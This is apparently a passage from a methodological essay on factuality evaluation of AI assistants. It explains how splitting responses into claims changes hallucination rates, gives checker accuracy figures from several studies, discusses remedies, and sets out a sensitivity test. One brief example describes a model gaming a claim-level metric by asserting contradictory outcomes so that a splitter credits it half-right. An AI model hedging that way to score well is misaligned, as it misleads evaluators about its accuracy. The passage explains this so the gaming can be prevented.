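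Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever one of claims *i* and *j* implies the other

The condition removes repeats, because two claims can't both stay if one follows from the other. The weight measures how surprising a claim is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here *H* is a set of statements that are true of almost anyone in the biographies, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from them has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0.

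The weights also keep a model from earning credit by covering every possibility. Suppose it writes that a coin landed both heads and tails. If a splitter turns this into two claims, one is right and the model scores 50%. Core would keep the combined claim, which is false, so the model would score 0%.

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary text, by less than half a point in one test of biographies but by 12 points in a medical one. And surprising claims aren't always the useful ones. A visitor who asks whether the library lends books needs to hear "Yes", even though that is the least surprising answer.

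### When splitting helps the checker

The checker makes mistakes, and their number depends on the size of the claims it receives. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three splitting methods with no splitting on the task of deciding whether a whole text was supported. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so 50% is no better than guessing.

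| Text | Checker | Unsplit | Split, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% to 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% to 76.8% |
| ChatGPT's answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% to 59.0% |
| ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% to 67.3% |

Splitting made MiniCheck clearly worse on the short claims from Wikipedia, and could help slightly or do harm elsewhere. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Small claims are easier to check, but every extra claim brings another chance of a bad split or a misleading search result. Splitting helps if:

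A(small) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

*A* is the checker's accuracy on claims of that size, *E* is the combined error from splitting and many searches, and *e* is the error from a single search. A strong checker is already accurate on whole claims, so splitting them helps it less.

They tested the explanation on texts made of one to nine single-sentence claims, using GPT-4o to divide each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, the F1 score fell steadily from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to a peak of 0.73 at six pieces, then fell to 0.62 at nine.

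Other studies broadly agree. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers performed best on claims of a different size from those a standard splitter produced. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps only when each small claim has its own matching evidence. In TriQua's tests with the evidence supplied, a recent model did best overall on short claims when it checked them whole.

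The effect of repairing bad splits varies. When Hu and colleagues had a model review and repair FActScore's splits of ChatGPT's answers, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. But repairing the mostly minor faults in *VetScore* changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average. It therefore makes sense to inspect a sample before deciding whether repairs are worth the effort.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (August 2026) shows how much splitting can change a count. It tested a small checker on news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. When the checker compared each whole summary with its article, its recall was 0.517, meaning it caught about half of the unfaithful summaries. Its precision was 0.833, so most of its flags were right. With splitting, recall rose to between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on which model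 split the summaries, but precision fell to between 0.58 and 0.64.

We can turn these figures into an effect on the count:

flagged summaries / unfaithful summaries = recall / precision

The unsplit check therefore flags 0.62 times as many summaries as are actually unfaithful, while the check with splitting flags about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many. If 30% of the summaries were unfaithful, the unsplit check would give a rate of about 19%, and the check with splitting would give between 45% and 52%.

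The researchers acknowledge that the two versions differ in more than splitting. The second also divided the article into sections of several sizes, and it flagged a summary if the evidence against any single claim was at least as strong as the evidence for it. That rule alone would raise recall and lower precision.

The same rule makes response-level rates sensitive to splitting. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, a fully correct turn split into 4 claims passes 81% of the time. The same turn passes only 54% of the time if it is split into 12 claims.

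### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most obvious remedy is to use one splitter for every assistant, so that a difference in method doesn't cut one assistant's text more finely than another's. A rule-based splitter such as Dentan and colleagues' also gives the same result every time. A language model may not, but saving its list of claims at least lets other people check the same list.

But one splitter can still affect assistants differently. Assistants A and B swapped places even though the same rule divided both texts. Splitters also make more mistakes on some styles of writing than others. With PredPatt, 94% of the claims from Alpaca 65B's biographies had support in the original sentences, compared with 83% for GPT-4's.

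**Removing duplicates** stops a model from gaining by repeating claims, and it reduces how many times one invention counts. In the 14-claim version of the library dialogue, "The prize was national" implies that there was a prize, so a filter like Core would probably drop "The building won a prize". That leaves 4 errors in 13 claims (31%). The filter wouldn't remove any of the claims about opening days, because being open on Tuesday doesn't imply being open on Wednesday.

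**Sampling a fixed number of claims** from each response, as HalluHard does, still leaves the rate dependent on the splitting, because someone has to split the response into claims before sampling them. In the assistant's first reply, a randomly chosen claim has a 67% chance of being wrong under the original split and a 25% chance with one claim per opening day.

**Weighting by text length** sounds more promising, since cutting up a sentence doesn't add any words to it. Each claim gets a weight equal to the number of words it came from, and if several claims share the same words, they divide the weight equally. For the library dialogue, this gives:

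| Split | Rate by claims | Rate by words |
|---|---|---|
| Days and hours joined | 50% | 56% |
| The original split | 43% | 47% |
| One claim per opening day | 25% | 31% |
| One claim per opening day, prize in three parts | 36% | 31% |
| Original split, prize in three parts | 56% | 47% |

When claims are weighted by length, dividing the prize no longer changes the rate, because its three parts share the same six words. Dividing the opening days still lowers the rate considerably, because most of the weight moves from the error to the five correct days. The weighting therefore works for claims that are entirely right or entirely wrong, but not for mixed ones. It also gives a wordy claim more influence than a short one, even though "Yes" may be the most important word in a conversation.

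Counting against a fixed list of source facts keeps the denominator from changing with the assistant's wording. In their VITAL study, Wanner and colleagues deleted the key information from answers to open-ended requests, which reduced the average number of claims from 29.0 to 20.0. The average number of facts drawn from the source documents stayed at 24.2.

However, someone has to decide how to split the source into facts. If the library's list has one fact for each opening day, it grows from 8 facts to 12, and the assistant has conveyed 9 of them (75%) instead of 4 (50%). The Sunday error disappears from the count, because the leaflet has no fact about Sundays to distort. The prize was never in this count. A fixed list is good for measuring omissions, but it needs a separate count of errors.

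**Reporting a range over several splits** is the only one of these remedies that shows the reader how much the rate depends on the splitting. For the library dialogue, the report would give 43% under the original split and 25% to 56% across the five splits. The range depends on which splits someone thought to try, and it isn't a margin of error. An extremely fine split could make it much wider. Reporting a range also takes more work, and two overlapping ranges don't show whether one assistant did better than the other under every split.

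I prefer to combine a saved list of claims from a single splitter, with duplicates removed, with a range from a small test like the one below.

### A short sensitivity test

The test needs about 50 responses from each assistant to the same questions. The responses, the reference and the labelling rules stay fixed throughout.

1. Split each response three ways. The coarse list has one claim per clause with all of its details, the standard list is the one used for the main count, and the fine list has one claim for every detail that could be wrong on its own.
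2. If a language model does the splitting, run the standard split a second time.
3. Label every list without looking at the labels on the others.
4. Compare each longer claim with its parts. If the longer claim is correct but a part is wrong, or the longer claim is wrong but every part is correct, look for a mistake.
5. Calculate each assistant's rate for every list, and the difference between the assistants.
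6. Put a margin of error on each difference by resampling whole questions, with both assistants' responses to each, as in the bootstrap described earlier.

The fourth step separates the real effects of splitting claims more finely from the effects of bad splits and bad labels. For example, it would show whether a splitter had dropped the "because" from the earlier claim about the reading room's 40 seats.

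Human labellers can save time by labelling only the fine list and counting a longer claim as wrong if any of its parts is wrong. They still need to check for connections lost in the splitting, such as that "because". A model judge should label each list separately, since its accuracy may change with the size of the claims.

The second run of the standard split shows how much the rate varies by chance. If the rates from the coarse and fine lists differ by no more than that, how finely the claims are split probably doesn't matter much for these assistants. If they differ by more but the same assistant stays ahead on every list, the ranking is reasonably safe, but the size of the lead should be reported as a range.

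If the order reverses, we can't tell from the claim-level rate which assistant is more accurate. You can often see why from the numbers of distorted and invented claims, as with assistants A and B. Someone choosing between those two would have to decide whether 20 statements that each have one wrong detail are worse than 15 with no basis.
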